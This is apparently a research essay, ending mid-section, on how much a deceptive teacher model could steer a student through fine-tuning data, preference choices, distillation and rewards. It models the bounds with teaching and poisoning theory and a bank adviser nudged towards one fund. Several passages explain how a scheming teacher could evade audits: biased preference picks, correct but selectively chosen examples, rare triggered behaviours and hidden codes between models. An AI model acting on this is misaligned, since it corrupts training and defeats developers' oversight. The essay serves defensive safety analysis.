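# How much can a deceptive teacher model steer a student it supervises?

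## Teachers, students and what counts as steering

Large language models are trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. People used to write the example answers and ratings for post-training, but other language models now do much of this work. The model that supplies the examples, labels, preferences or scores is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*. A teacher whose aims differ from its developer's could use its position to shape the student.

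Cost explains much of the shift. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement costs 1 to 10 dollars or more, while the same judgement from a model costs less than a cent. Models also became good enough to do the work, which Lambert says they could not do reliably until the generation of GPT-4. They now help at every stage of making training data, from writing prompts to checking answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that when developers reward a model for behaving well, an AI usually judges the behaviour against a written set of rules. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI agents also generate and filter pretraining data, and that people look at very little of what the agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts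 a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

Suppose a bank uses a stronger model to teach a weaker one to advise customers on their savings. Unknown to the bank, the teacher's goal is to make the adviser favour one product, the Alder fund, whether or not it suits the customer.

### Four ways to act on a student

A model's *policy* gives the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each possible response $y$ to each prompt $x$. For example, when asked where to put 10,000 dollars, the bank's adviser might recommend Alder in 20% of its answers. Training changes these probabilities, and the *target policy* is the one a deceptive teacher wants the student to have after training.

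The plainest channel is writing. The teacher composes responses and the student learns to reproduce them, which is *supervised fine-tuning*. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi_s(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big],$$

where $\pi_s$ is the student's policy and $x_i$ is the $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the teacher's text. The loss falls as the student gives each of those tokens a higher probability. If the teacher writes 10,000 sample answers and recommends Alder in half of them, the student picks up the habit along with the phrasing. The bank can at least read all 10,000.

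A teacher can also steer without writing any advice. A developer shows it a prompt and two candidate answers, the teacher picks the better one, and the student learns to produce answers like the ones picked. To steer the student, the teacher tends to pick the answer that names Alder. When both answers are sound, each choice is defensible by itself, so a reviewer who checks a handful of pairs will see only judgement calls. The reviewer would have to tally the choices over many pairs to see the bias.

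In *off-policy distillation* the student learns from the teacher's full next-token probabilities on text that the student did not write. At each point $c$ in the text, the student minimises

$$-\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid c)\log \pi_s(a \mid c),$$

a sum over every token $a$ in the vocabulary, with $\pi_T$ the teacher's policy. The teacher's text might run "I would put the money in an index fund" and look harmless to anyone who reads it. But at the word after "in", the teacher may also have given Alder a probability of 0.30, and the student moves towards that number too. Lambert notes that teacher and student must normally share a tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, so the method thrives mostly within one laboratory's own family of models.

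In the remaining channel, the student writes and the teacher scores. In *on-policy distillation*, each token of the student's answer gets the score $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_s$. If the student gave "Alder" a probability of 0.10 and the teacher would have given it 0.40, the score is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher's probability were 0.05, the score would be about −0.69 and training would make the word less likely. Developers also have teachers grade whole answers against a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. A teacher that writes the rubric could include the criterion "names a specific product".

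Unlike a teacher that writes the answers a student learns from, a teacher that only scores the student's answers is limited by what the student already produces. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that feedback on the tokens a student produces gives little direct push towards a token it almost never produces. If the adviser never names Alder, no score can reward it for doing so. The limit loosens during training if the adviser names Alder even once in a hundred answers, because it will earn a few rewards for it, name it more often, and earn more. Askin and colleagues suggest that this repeated sampling may give the teacher more opportunity to steer the student, since the teacher keeps scoring the student's behaviour as it changes.

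### Measuring a change in policy

Two measures of distance between policies recur in the theory. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

With two possible outcomes, the total variation distance between two policies is the difference between the probabilities they assign to the same outcome. If training takes the adviser from recommending Alder 20% of the time to 50%, the distance is 0.30. It ranges from 0 for identical policies to 1 for policies that share no outcomes.

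*KL divergence* weighs the ratios of the probabilities, and its unit with natural logarithms is the nat:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

For the same change, with $P$ the adviser after training and $Q$ the adviser before, the KL divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.8) \approx 0.22$ nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.19 nats, so the order matters.

The direction of the divergence sometimes matters a great deal. Off-policy distillation minimises the divergence of the teacher from the student, and on-policy distillation minimises the divergence of the student from the teacher. Suppose a teacher recommends the Alder fund 30% of the time and a student never does. The off-policy divergence is infinite, because the student gives zero probability to something the teacher does, so training strongly pushes the student to start recommending the fund. The on-policy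 divergence is only $\ln(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$ nats, a modest penalty that might persist indefinitely.

Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures: $d_{TV} \le \sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For the adviser's move from 20% to 50%, it gives an upper bound of 0.33, close to the true distance of 0.30. From 2 nats upward, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out, because total variation distance can't exceed 1. For that range, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $d_{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-D_{KL}}}$, whose bound stays below 1 for any finite divergence.

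### Influence, budget and anchor

A teacher's *influence* is the difference between the student trained with it and the same student trained without it, on prompts that matter in use. If the bank made this comparison by deleting the teacher's data, the adviser would be worse at everything, and ordinary teaching would count as steering. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, avoid this by using a second teacher that follows the same procedure but lacks the trait under study. They train a matched student on its data and subtract that student's score. In one of their safety tests, AI judges marked as unsafe 33.7% of answers from students of a teacher with an "evil" system prompt and 2.0% of answers from the control students, so the influence was 31.7 percentage points.

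That figure belongs to one teacher with one way of producing data. A developer who doesn't know what the teacher is up to needs the worst case. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write the teacher's task as an optimisation: choose a dataset that brings the learner as close as possible to a target, subject to a cost of at most $B$. Dropping the particular target and asking how far any such teacher could move the student gives

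$$I(B) = \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}_B} d(\pi_T, \pi_0).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the set of strategies open to a teacher with budget $B$, $\pi_T$ is the student's policy after training under strategy $T$, $\pi_0$ is its policy after training without the teacher's interference, and $d$ is a chosen measure of distance. The supremum, $\sup$, is in effect the largest value. An experiment tries only one or a few strategies, so it can only give a lower bound on the teacher's influence. An upper bound requires a proof that covers every strategy, including those nobody has thought of.

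The *poisoning budget* $B$ is how much of the training signal the teacher may corrupt, measured as a number or a share of examples. A fixed number becomes a smaller share as the dataset grows. For example, 500 bad answers are 1% of 50,000 but 0.01% of five million. A teacher that writes all of the data has no formal limit, but it may still hold back to avoid detection. If the bank would notice Alder in half the answers but not in a twentieth of them, the teacher's effective budget is a twentieth.

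An *anchor* is a part of the training objective that the teacher does not control. One kind is *trusted data*, examples that the developer knows to be correct and to come from someone other than the teacher, such as 5,000 answers by the bank's own licensed advisers. Another is a penalty for drifting from a *reference policy*, a fixed earlier model. With both in place the student minimises

$$L_{\text{teacher}}(\pi) + \lambda L_{\text{trusted}}(\pi) + \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

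where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set how heavily each anchor counts. Anchors can put a ceiling on influence, but it is a ceiling on whatever quantity the anchor measures, which is usually an average over prompts.

### Average change and the rare act

An average over all prompts can miss nearly everything a deceptive teacher is trying to change. Suppose the adviser handles a million prompts a month, and one in 10,000 comes from a new retiree asking where to put an entire pension. The teacher raises the probability of "put all of it in Alder" from 1% to 90% on these prompts and leaves all other behaviour unchanged.

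| | On the retirees' prompts | Averaged over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.89 | 0.000089 |
| KL divergence from the earlier policy | 3.8 nats | 0.00038 nats |

About 100 retirees ask each month. Before the change, on average one of them would have received the bad advice, and now 90 do. A seemingly strict rule that held average KL divergence below 0.01 nats would still allow this, because the limit is roughly 26 times the divergence this change produces. Random testing does not help much either, because a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none from these retirees.

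For a single harmful act $h$ on a prompt $x$, the relevant quantity is $|\pi_T(h \mid x) - \pi_0(h \mid x)|$, which a bound on the average over prompts constrains only weakly. A prompt feature that switches the behaviour on is called a *trigger*, and the behaviour is called a *backdoor*. A target policy does not need a trigger. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists among its main concerns a secretly loyal model that pursues a hidden goal all the time, without a password, and uses its own judgement about when to act.

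Harm can also be spread thinly across all prompts. An adviser that invents a guaranteed return for Alder once in 10,000 answers has a total variation distance of 0.0001 on every prompt, but at a million answers a month it still gives 100 false guarantees. Rates like this are realistic for models that no one has tampered with. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports queries for which a harmful output appeared only after 10,000 samples or more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

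### Mistaken, tainted and steering teachers

A teacher can push a student towards Alder unintentionally. For example, an honest teacher using an old price list might wrongly treat Alder as the fund with the lowest fees on the market. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel over many labels, but a student trained on fifty thousand labels with the same error will learn that error very well. Still, the error stays the same when someone checks for it, so an audit of a few hundred labels against current prices should find it.

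Other teachers have a trait that they make no attempt to pass on. Askin and colleagues build such a teacher by fine-tuning a model on bad responses in one narrow area, such as financial advice. They then have it teach a student on harmless prompts, without asking it to influence the student. The student may still pick up the trait, sometimes from data with no visible connection to it, an effect known as *subliminal learning*.

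A steering teacher chooses its output for the effect on the student. Developers mainly fear a model that schemes, which Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) defines as covertly pursuing goals misaligned with the developer's. Pistillo and colleagues say such a model might corrupt pretraining or post-training data, preference datasets, and the reward models and classifiers that developers build from them. The worst-case definition of influence is designed for a steering teacher. It also covers mistaken and tainted teachers, since a steering teacher could choose to do whatever they do, but it may badly overstate the harm they are likely to cause.

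A teacher can steer a student without lying. Zhu and colleagues distinguish a teacher that may give an example any label from one that must label every example correctly but can still choose which examples to show. The bank's teacher could fill the training set with customers for whom Alder really is the best choice. Every answer would be correct, but the adviser would get a distorted idea of how often to recommend the fund.

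### What the answers depend on

Estimates of a teacher's influence vary widely, largely because they rest on different assumptions about the teacher's position, including what it knows about the student. Zhu and colleagues describe a range from a "clearbox" student, whose learning algorithm the teacher fully knows, to a "blackbox" student, which the teacher can only feed data and observe. Partial knowledge can make the teacher less precise. For example, if a student shrinks its estimates towards zero, the teacher can exaggerate its examples to compensate, but it needs to know the amount of shrinkage to hit its target exactly with a finite dataset. It may be able to learn this by querying the student between lessons. A teacher from the same model family as its student starts with much of this knowledge.

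The teacher's control over the data also varies, from a fraction of a percent of the examples in some results to all of them in others. A teacher may write the answers but not choose the prompts, or it may score text that another model wrote. The bank's teacher is in a much stronger position if it also runs the filter meant to catch bad data.

The student also learns from its pretraining, answers by people, other teachers, and any anchors. Most of the theory assumes the student treats its data as an ordinary sample and does not suspect that anyone chose it. An adviser that has already read thousands of independent comparisons of pension funds may be harder to steer than one whose only source on pensions is the teacher, but that depends on how much weight the later training gives each source.

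## Theory: how few examples a teacher needs when it controls all the data

A teacher is strongest when the student has no other source to learn from. In the simple models that theorists have solved, such a teacher can usually bring the student to any target, so the main question is how many examples it needs. Theorists call the smallest sufficient number the *teaching dimension*. The definition comes from Shinohara and Miyano (1991) and Goldman and Kearns (1995). Their student keeps a list of possible rules and crosses out each one that conflicts with an example, and teaching succeeds when only the target remains.

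### A cut-off on a line

Suppose the student is the bank's adviser and has to learn one number, a cut-off between 0 and 100,000 dollars. It will recommend the Alder fund to every customer with at least that much in savings. If it sees 1,000 random customers with correct answers, neighbouring customers' savings are about 100 dollars apart, so it can't locate the cut-off much more precisely than that. If it chooses which customers to ask about, it can halve the remaining range each time and reach the same precision in ten questions. A teacher that wants the cut-off at 40,000 dollars needs only two examples, a customer with 39,950 dollars marked "no" and one with 40,050 dollars marked "yes". Zhu and colleagues make this comparison and point out that two examples are enough at any precision. Getting within a dollar would take around 100,000 random customers, but the teacher could do it with two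 customers whose savings are closer together.

In symbols, the teaching dimension of a target rule $h^*$ for a learning algorithm $A$ is

$$TD(h^*, A) = \min\{|D| : A(D) = \{h^*\}\},$$

where $D$ is a training set and $A(D)$ is the set of rules that remain after training on it. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, work through a version with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and eleven possible cut-offs. The cut-off 9 takes two examples, 8 marked "no" and 9 marked "yes". A cut-off at either end of the range takes only one, because there is nothing beyond it to rule out. The teaching dimension of a whole class of rules is that of its hardest member.

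That member can be much harder to teach than the rest. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) shows this with an example that can be adapted to the bank. Suppose the adviser can recommend exactly one of 500 funds, or none. A single example, "Alder: yes", teaches it to recommend only Alder. Teaching it to recommend nothing takes 500 examples, because it might still recommend any fund the teacher leaves out. In this class of rules, at least, teaching one bad habit takes far fewer examples than ruling out all of them.

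The teachers described so far write their own examples. *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset* (Ma, Nowak and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher that can only pick from $n$ random examples with correct labels. The student puts its cut-off midway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes", so training on all $n$ examples leaves an error of order $1/n$. If the teacher gives it only the pair that lies most symmetrically around the true cut-off, the error falls to order $1/n^2$, because there are on the order of $n^2$ pairs to choose from.

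Ma and colleagues had a helpful teacher in mind, but a dishonest one can mislead the same student. Suppose the right cut-off is 50,000 dollars. The teacher shows the student a customer with 10,000 dollars, marked "no", and one with 52,000 dollars, marked "yes". The student puts the cut-off at the midpoint, 31,000 dollars. Both labels are correct, so an audit of them would find nothing wrong.

### The price of a confident student

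Most students in actual use do not keep lists of rules. If the cut-off can be any real number, no finite set of examples leaves exactly one candidate, so the classical teaching dimension is infinite. Liu and Zhu found this odd, because two examples are plainly enough for a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as it can from both classes. They therefore worked out the teaching dimension of linear learners, which choose a list of weights $\theta$ by minimising

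$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i^\top \theta,\, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

Here $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing example $i$ (a customer's age and savings, say), $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions. The last term pulls the weights towards zero, with a strength set by $\lambda$. In logistic regression, where the student's probability for "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-x^\top\theta})$, the number of examples needed to teach target weights $\theta^*$ exactly is

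$$\left\lceil \frac{\lambda \|\theta^*\|^2}{0.2785} \right\rceil,$$

with the brackets meaning "round up". For $\lambda = 1$ and target weights of length 3, this gives $9/0.2785 \approx 32.3$, so the teacher needs 33 examples.

The constant measures how hard one example can push. For training to settle at the target, the combined push of the examples has to balance the pull towards zero. Measured along the target, that pull is $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2$, which is 9 here. The push of one example is

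$$\frac{t}{1+e^t}, \qquad t = y\,x^\top\theta^*,$$

where $t$ expresses how firmly the target weights favour the example's label ($y$ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no"). An example with $t$ near zero has little to do with the direction in which the teacher wants to move the student. If $t$ is large, the student at the target already predicts the label with near certainty, and there is hardly any error left to learn from. The push peaks at 0.2785, when $t$ is about 1.28.

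Because of this ceiling on each example, the teacher needs more examples when the pull towards zero is stronger. Doubling $\lambda$ raises the count from 33 to 65. Doubling the length of the target weights instead raises it to 130, because the count grows with the square of the length. Liu and Zhu compare the pull to a prior belief, which takes more evidence to overcome when the student holds it more strongly. Longer weights make the student's predictions more confident, so the teacher uses most of its examples to build confidence. To control only which answer the student favours, and not how strongly, it needs one example, or two if the student also learns a constant offset.

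The number of examples needed also depends on the type of learner. For the same target and the same $\lambda$, a support vector machine needs nine examples. Ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of "yes" or "no", needs only one, because the teacher can label that example with as extreme a number as necessary. None of these formulas includes the number of features, so a student with a million weights needs no more examples than one with ten, provided the target weights have the same length.

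Liu and Zhu's 33 examples are identical copies, which any reviewer would notice. But the teacher can disguise them without adding more examples. If it gives one customer a value for a feature that has no bearing on the target, and gives another customer the opposite value, the two effects cancel and the student learns the same model.

Whether the training objective sums or averages the losses matters more. Liu and Zhu sum them, so each further example adds force against a fixed pull towards zero, and the pull only increases the number of examples the teacher needs. Many training programs average the losses instead, and then extra copies of an example change nothing. The teacher can then reach a target only if $\lambda\|\theta^*\|^2 \le 0.2785$. For $\lambda = 1$, this rules out any target longer than about 0.53, however many examples the teacher writes.

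### The same problem for a tutor and an attacker

Zhu and colleagues write the general teaching problem as one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = A(D).$$

The student solves the inner problem, which is ordinary training on $D$. The teacher solves the outer problem of finding a dataset whose trained student, $\hat\theta$, is closest to its target at an acceptable cost. The target is specified in the teaching risk, and the mathematics is the same whether that target is the correct rule for sorting rocks or a rule that sends pensions to the Alder fund.

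An attacker who tampers with an existing dataset $D_0$ solves a close variant,

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\hat\theta - \theta^*\| + \eta\|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = A(D_0 + \delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the data and its size stands for the risk of detection. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that keeps adapting to incoming mail. An attacker who knows the algorithm can send emails designed to shift the filter's threshold until certain spam gets through. For the use of teaching theory in attacks of this kind, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, refer back to Mei and Zhu (2015).

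A teaching dimension is therefore also the minimum number of examples an attacker needs to take over the student. If 33 examples can teach a logistic student good advice, 33 can teach it bad advice with weights of the same length, and any change that reduces the number needed for teaching also helps the attacker. This count applies when the attacker supplies all the training data. If the data also includes honest examples that contradict the target, the attacker has to outweigh them too. Attacks on preference data, where the student learns from choices between two answers, build on the same logistic formula.

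### What the teacher must know about the student

These counts assume that the teacher knows the student's learning algorithm in full. In a ridge regression with one weight, a target weight of 2 and $\lambda = 1$, a student given an honest example with input 1 and label 2 learns a weight of 1, because the penalty halves the estimate. To make the student learn exactly 2, the teacher has to change the label to 4. But if $\lambda$ is really 3, the student learns 1 from that changed example.

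A teacher that doesn't know $\lambda$ can't set the student's weight exactly, but it can get close. With input 10 and label 20.2, the student learns 2 if $\lambda$ is 1 and about 1.96 if $\lambda$ is 3, because $\lambda$ has less effect when the input is larger. A deceptive teacher rarely needs to be exact, so its not knowing $\lambda$ doesn't offer much protection here.

Devidze and colleagues show that some kinds of ignorance hurt a teacher much more than others. Their student gives every possible rule a score and picks each rule with probability proportional to its score. Each example that contradicts a rule multiplies its score by $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ now stands for the learning rate. The teacher may misjudge the starting scores, which represent the student's prior beliefs. If its estimate of every starting score is within 20% of the truth, the student's error is at most $1.2/0.8 =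 1.5$ times the teacher's goal.

There is no comparable guarantee for the learning rate. Devidze and colleagues prove that, for a misjudgement of any size, some teaching problems leave the student with an error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing. Suppose, for example, that the teacher wants to cut a rival rule's score to 1% of its starting value and believes that $\eta$ is 0.9. It would then expect two examples to be enough. If $\eta$ is really 0.1, two examples leave the score at 81%, and the teacher needs 44 to reach 1%.

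In their experiments, teaching failed mainly because the teacher's estimate of how much the student had learned was wrong, so it stopped at the wrong time. They address this by checking the student's actual progress. This increases the risk for a developer whose teacher works in rounds, because a deceptive teacher could make the same check between rounds. A teacher that scores the student's answers throughout training, as in on-policy distillation, gets this information as part of its normal work.

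A teacher that can't observe the student could instead write data that works on many possible students. Luo and Xu (2025), in *Utility Boundary of Dataset Distillation*, estimate what this costs. Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic examples that train a model almost as well. With $k$ synthetic examples, the gap in performance that remains above a fixed floor is of order

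$$\sqrt{H/k},$$

where $H$ is the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different training set-ups that the data must serve. They prove a matching lower bound, so $k$ has to grow in proportion to $H$. Because of the logarithm, hedging is cheap: covering 100 distinct set-ups takes about twice as many examples as covering 10. The proof requires that training contract steadily towards a solution, which is a strong assumption for a large network. If something like it does hold, a developer gains little by keeping the optimiser or the exact architecture secret from the teacher.

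### Codes between teacher and student

A teacher and a student that agree on a code in advance need almost no data. Suppose they number 1,000 customers and 1,000 policies from 1 to 1,000. To teach policy 417, the teacher shows customer 417 with a correct label. The student ignores the label and identifies the policy from the customer's number. Theorists call this collusion and exclude it, because otherwise one example could teach any policy and the teaching dimension would be meaningless.

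Goldman and Mathias proposed the standard rule against it in 1996. Every example must carry the label that is correct under the target, and a student that settles on the target after seeing the teaching set must stay with it after seeing any further examples that are also correct under the target. The numbering code breaks this rule. Suppose policies 12 and 417 agree about customers 12 and 417. A student that has seen both customers would have to stay with policy 12 because customer 12 teaches it, and with policy 417 because customer 417 teaches it, but it can choose only one.

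Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a teaching model around this conflict. A teaching scheme is *non-clashing* if no two targets both fit the combined examples that the scheme assigns to them. The *no-clash teaching dimension* is the smallest number k for which some non-clashing scheme assigns at most k examples to every target. They prove that any scheme obeying Goldman and Mathias's rule needs at least k examples for some target.

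Their small example has four funds. Suppose the bank arranges Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood in a circle, and the adviser may recommend exactly two adjacent funds.

| Target: recommend only | Classical teaching set | No-clash teaching set |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch | Alder, Birch | Alder |
| Birch and Cedar | Birch, Cedar | Birch |
| Cedar and Dogwood | Cedar, Dogwood | Cedar |
| Dogwood and Alder | Dogwood, Alder | Dogwood |

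"Alder: yes" fits two of the targets, so a student that only eliminates contradicted rules needs a second example. In the no-clash scheme, the student takes a lone fund to be the first of its pair, going round the circle, so it reads this example as Alder and Birch. This is safe because a teacher whose target was Dogwood and Alder would have shown Dogwood, which doesn't fit Alder and Birch. Further correct examples can't mislead the student. Changing how the student reads the lesson lowers the dimension from 2 to 1.

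Goldman and Mathias's rule removes the crudest codes but still lets the teacher and student rely on shared expectations. Theorists impose the rule on their models, but nothing enforces it on two language models. If the two share an ancestor, they might also share a convention that nobody wrote down, and hidden signals do pass between similar models. A shared origin is not always necessary, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes preference pairs, selected with one model, that also shifted four unrelated models.

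The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way, and it governs how many random examples a student needs. In every known case the no-clash dimension is no larger than the VC dimension, but nobody has proved that this always holds. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) lists the general question as open but settles it for one family of rules, each consisting of a point and its neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. Two examples per rule are always enough for this family, while the best earlier bound was five. A general proof would mean that a teacher using the best collusion-free scheme never needs more examples than the VC dimension of the student's class of rules.

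### What carries over to neural networks

Nobody knows the teaching dimension of the neural networks that developers train. Liu and Zhu's proofs depend on an objective with a single lowest point. If the teacher's examples put that point at the target, training has to end there. A neural network's loss has many low points, and which one training reaches depends partly on the starting weights and the order of the examples.

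A deceptive teacher also wants a certain behaviour rather than one exact setting of the weights. Many settings may produce that behaviour, which should make the teacher's task easier. On the other hand, a pretrained student has already learned from a huge amount of text, and the teacher may have to overcome some of that learning. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the 33 examples from the logistic case can't serve as a lower or an upper bound for a language model.

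*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations* (Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi, 2026) gives the closest result for networks. They analyse a two-layer network learning a function of $d$ inputs that depends on only $r$ directions among them. Ordinary training needs at least on the order of $d^2$ examples. Kinoshita and colleagues prove that about $r^2$ synthetic examples can replace these in the first phase of training, which shapes the hidden layer, and that one is enough when $r = 1$. A separate small dataset then sets the output layer. In a test with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units, one synthetic example was enough for the first phase, while a random example from the original data was not.

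The proof assumes that the student's starting weights are known and fixed, and that the inputs are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The teacher needs few synthetic examples, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In the single-direction case, the guarantee requires an amount of original data and a number of simulated starting points that both grow like $d^4$. This tradeoff would suit an attacker who can poison only a few examples but has a lot of hardware.

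In this theory, the number of examples needed depends on how complicated the target is, and experiments with image classifiers suggest the same. Kinoshita and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on 500 distilled images gave about 98% accuracy on handwritten digits but only about 54% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. By analogy, a teacher might need very few examples to convey "always favour Alder" and a lot more to convey a scheme with many conditions and exceptions.

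Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have been studied less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, study a single layer of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the parts of its input. They show that training this layer by gradient descent follows the same course as the learning process in one branch of teaching theory. This justifies using a simple strategy from that branch, which is to teach, at each stage, the examples on which the student's output is furthest from the target. The strategy cut the time to fine-tune language models by 13% with no loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues do not derive how many examples would be enough, and a saving of 13% is far smaller than the drop from 1,000 examples to two.

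Language models also break the assumption, unstated in most of the theory, that a student can tell whether an example fits a rule. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) drop this assumption in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*. They asked GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, whether numbers up to 1,000 were multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17, and recorded how often it was wrong about each number. Then they gave it a single number as a lesson and asked which of the five divided it. When the lesson was a number the model seldom misjudged, its error was always below 10% and often zero. A teacher that ignored which numbers the model misjudged risked errors that were often above 50%. The lessons were part of the prompt and changed no weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training. It does imply that a teacher must also know which examples its student is likely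 to misread.

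## Theory: steering a policy through preference data

A teacher that only scores the student's answers, or picks the better of two, gives the student no answers to copy, so it can steer the student only through scores or choices that make its target policy look best.

### Changing the rewards

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, study a student that learns by reinforcement. The student moves through a series of states (for a chatbot, the conversation so far), takes an action in each, and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. An attacker can change the rewards and the transitions, meaning which state follows an action. For example, a model that plays the customer in practice conversations could change the transitions. The attack succeeds when the attacker's target policy earns more than every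 other policy by at least a chosen margin.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to make the target policy beat the policies that differ from it for a single kind of customer. If the bank's adviser serves ten kinds of customer and can recommend four products, it has $4^{10}$ possible policies, about a million, but the target only has to beat 30 of them.

Suppose all the customers are retirees, and the honest reward is 0.8 for recommending an index fund and 0.5 for recommending Alder. To make Alder the better choice by a margin of 0.1, the attacker can leave its reward alone and cut the index fund's to 0.4. The better the honest alternatives to the target, the more the attacker has to change, but it can always succeed by changing rewards. Changing only the transitions fails if every later state is worth the same to the student, because it then makes no difference which one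 comes next.

When the student learns as it goes, the attacker needs to falsify less over time. In the example, the attacker falsifies a reward only when the adviser recommends the index fund, and the adviser does this less often as it learns to recommend Alder. For students whose mistakes become rare with practice, the average amount of falsification per step tends to zero. A reviewer who sampled the rewards late in training would find almost all of them unaltered. The attacker needs to know the true rewards and transitions, but not the student's learning algorithm.

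### Two students that learn from choices

Student language models usually learn from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, rather than from a table of rewards that an attacker could edit. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) work out, for two kinds of student, how many pairs a teacher must add to $n$ existing ones to bring the student within a given tolerance of a target policy.

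*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model supplies the preferences, has two steps. The student first fits a reward model $r$, in which the probability that answer $y$ beats answer $y'$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

A lead of 1 in reward means that $y$ wins 73% of the time. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, with weights $\omega$, and a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\omega\|^2$ keeps the weights small. In the second step, the student maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. For single answers, the best policy is

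$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Because the formula divides the reward by $\beta$, a small reward lead can have a large effect. Suppose the reference policy recommends Alder 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. A reward lead of $0.1 \ln 4 \approx 0.14$ raises that to 50%. If the data is plentiful and $\lambda$ negligible, a teacher can create this lead by picking the Alder answer in 53.5% of pairs that ought to be even. If the teacher picks it in 59%, the adviser recommends Alder 90% of the time. An auditor would have to tally about 800 such pairs to distinguish a rate of 53.5% from chance.

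*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model. It turns the formula for the best policy around, so that $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ takes the place of the reward, and fits the policy to the choices directly. In the version that Nika and colleagues analyse, the student minimises

$$-\sum \ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2,$$

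where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With plentiful data and a negligible $\lambda$, the 53.5% lean moves this student just as far as the RLHF student.

The policies in both cases are *log-linear*, meaning that the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\psi(x,y)\cdot\theta}$. The features $\psi$ are fixed, and training changes only the weights $\theta$. The parameter distance $\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|$ between the target and the reference policy measures how big a change the teacher wants. If the features of the Alder answer and its rival differ by one unit along the direction of change, a distance of 10 raises the probability that the adviser recommends Alder from 50% to 99.995%.

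### Pairs needed against RLHF

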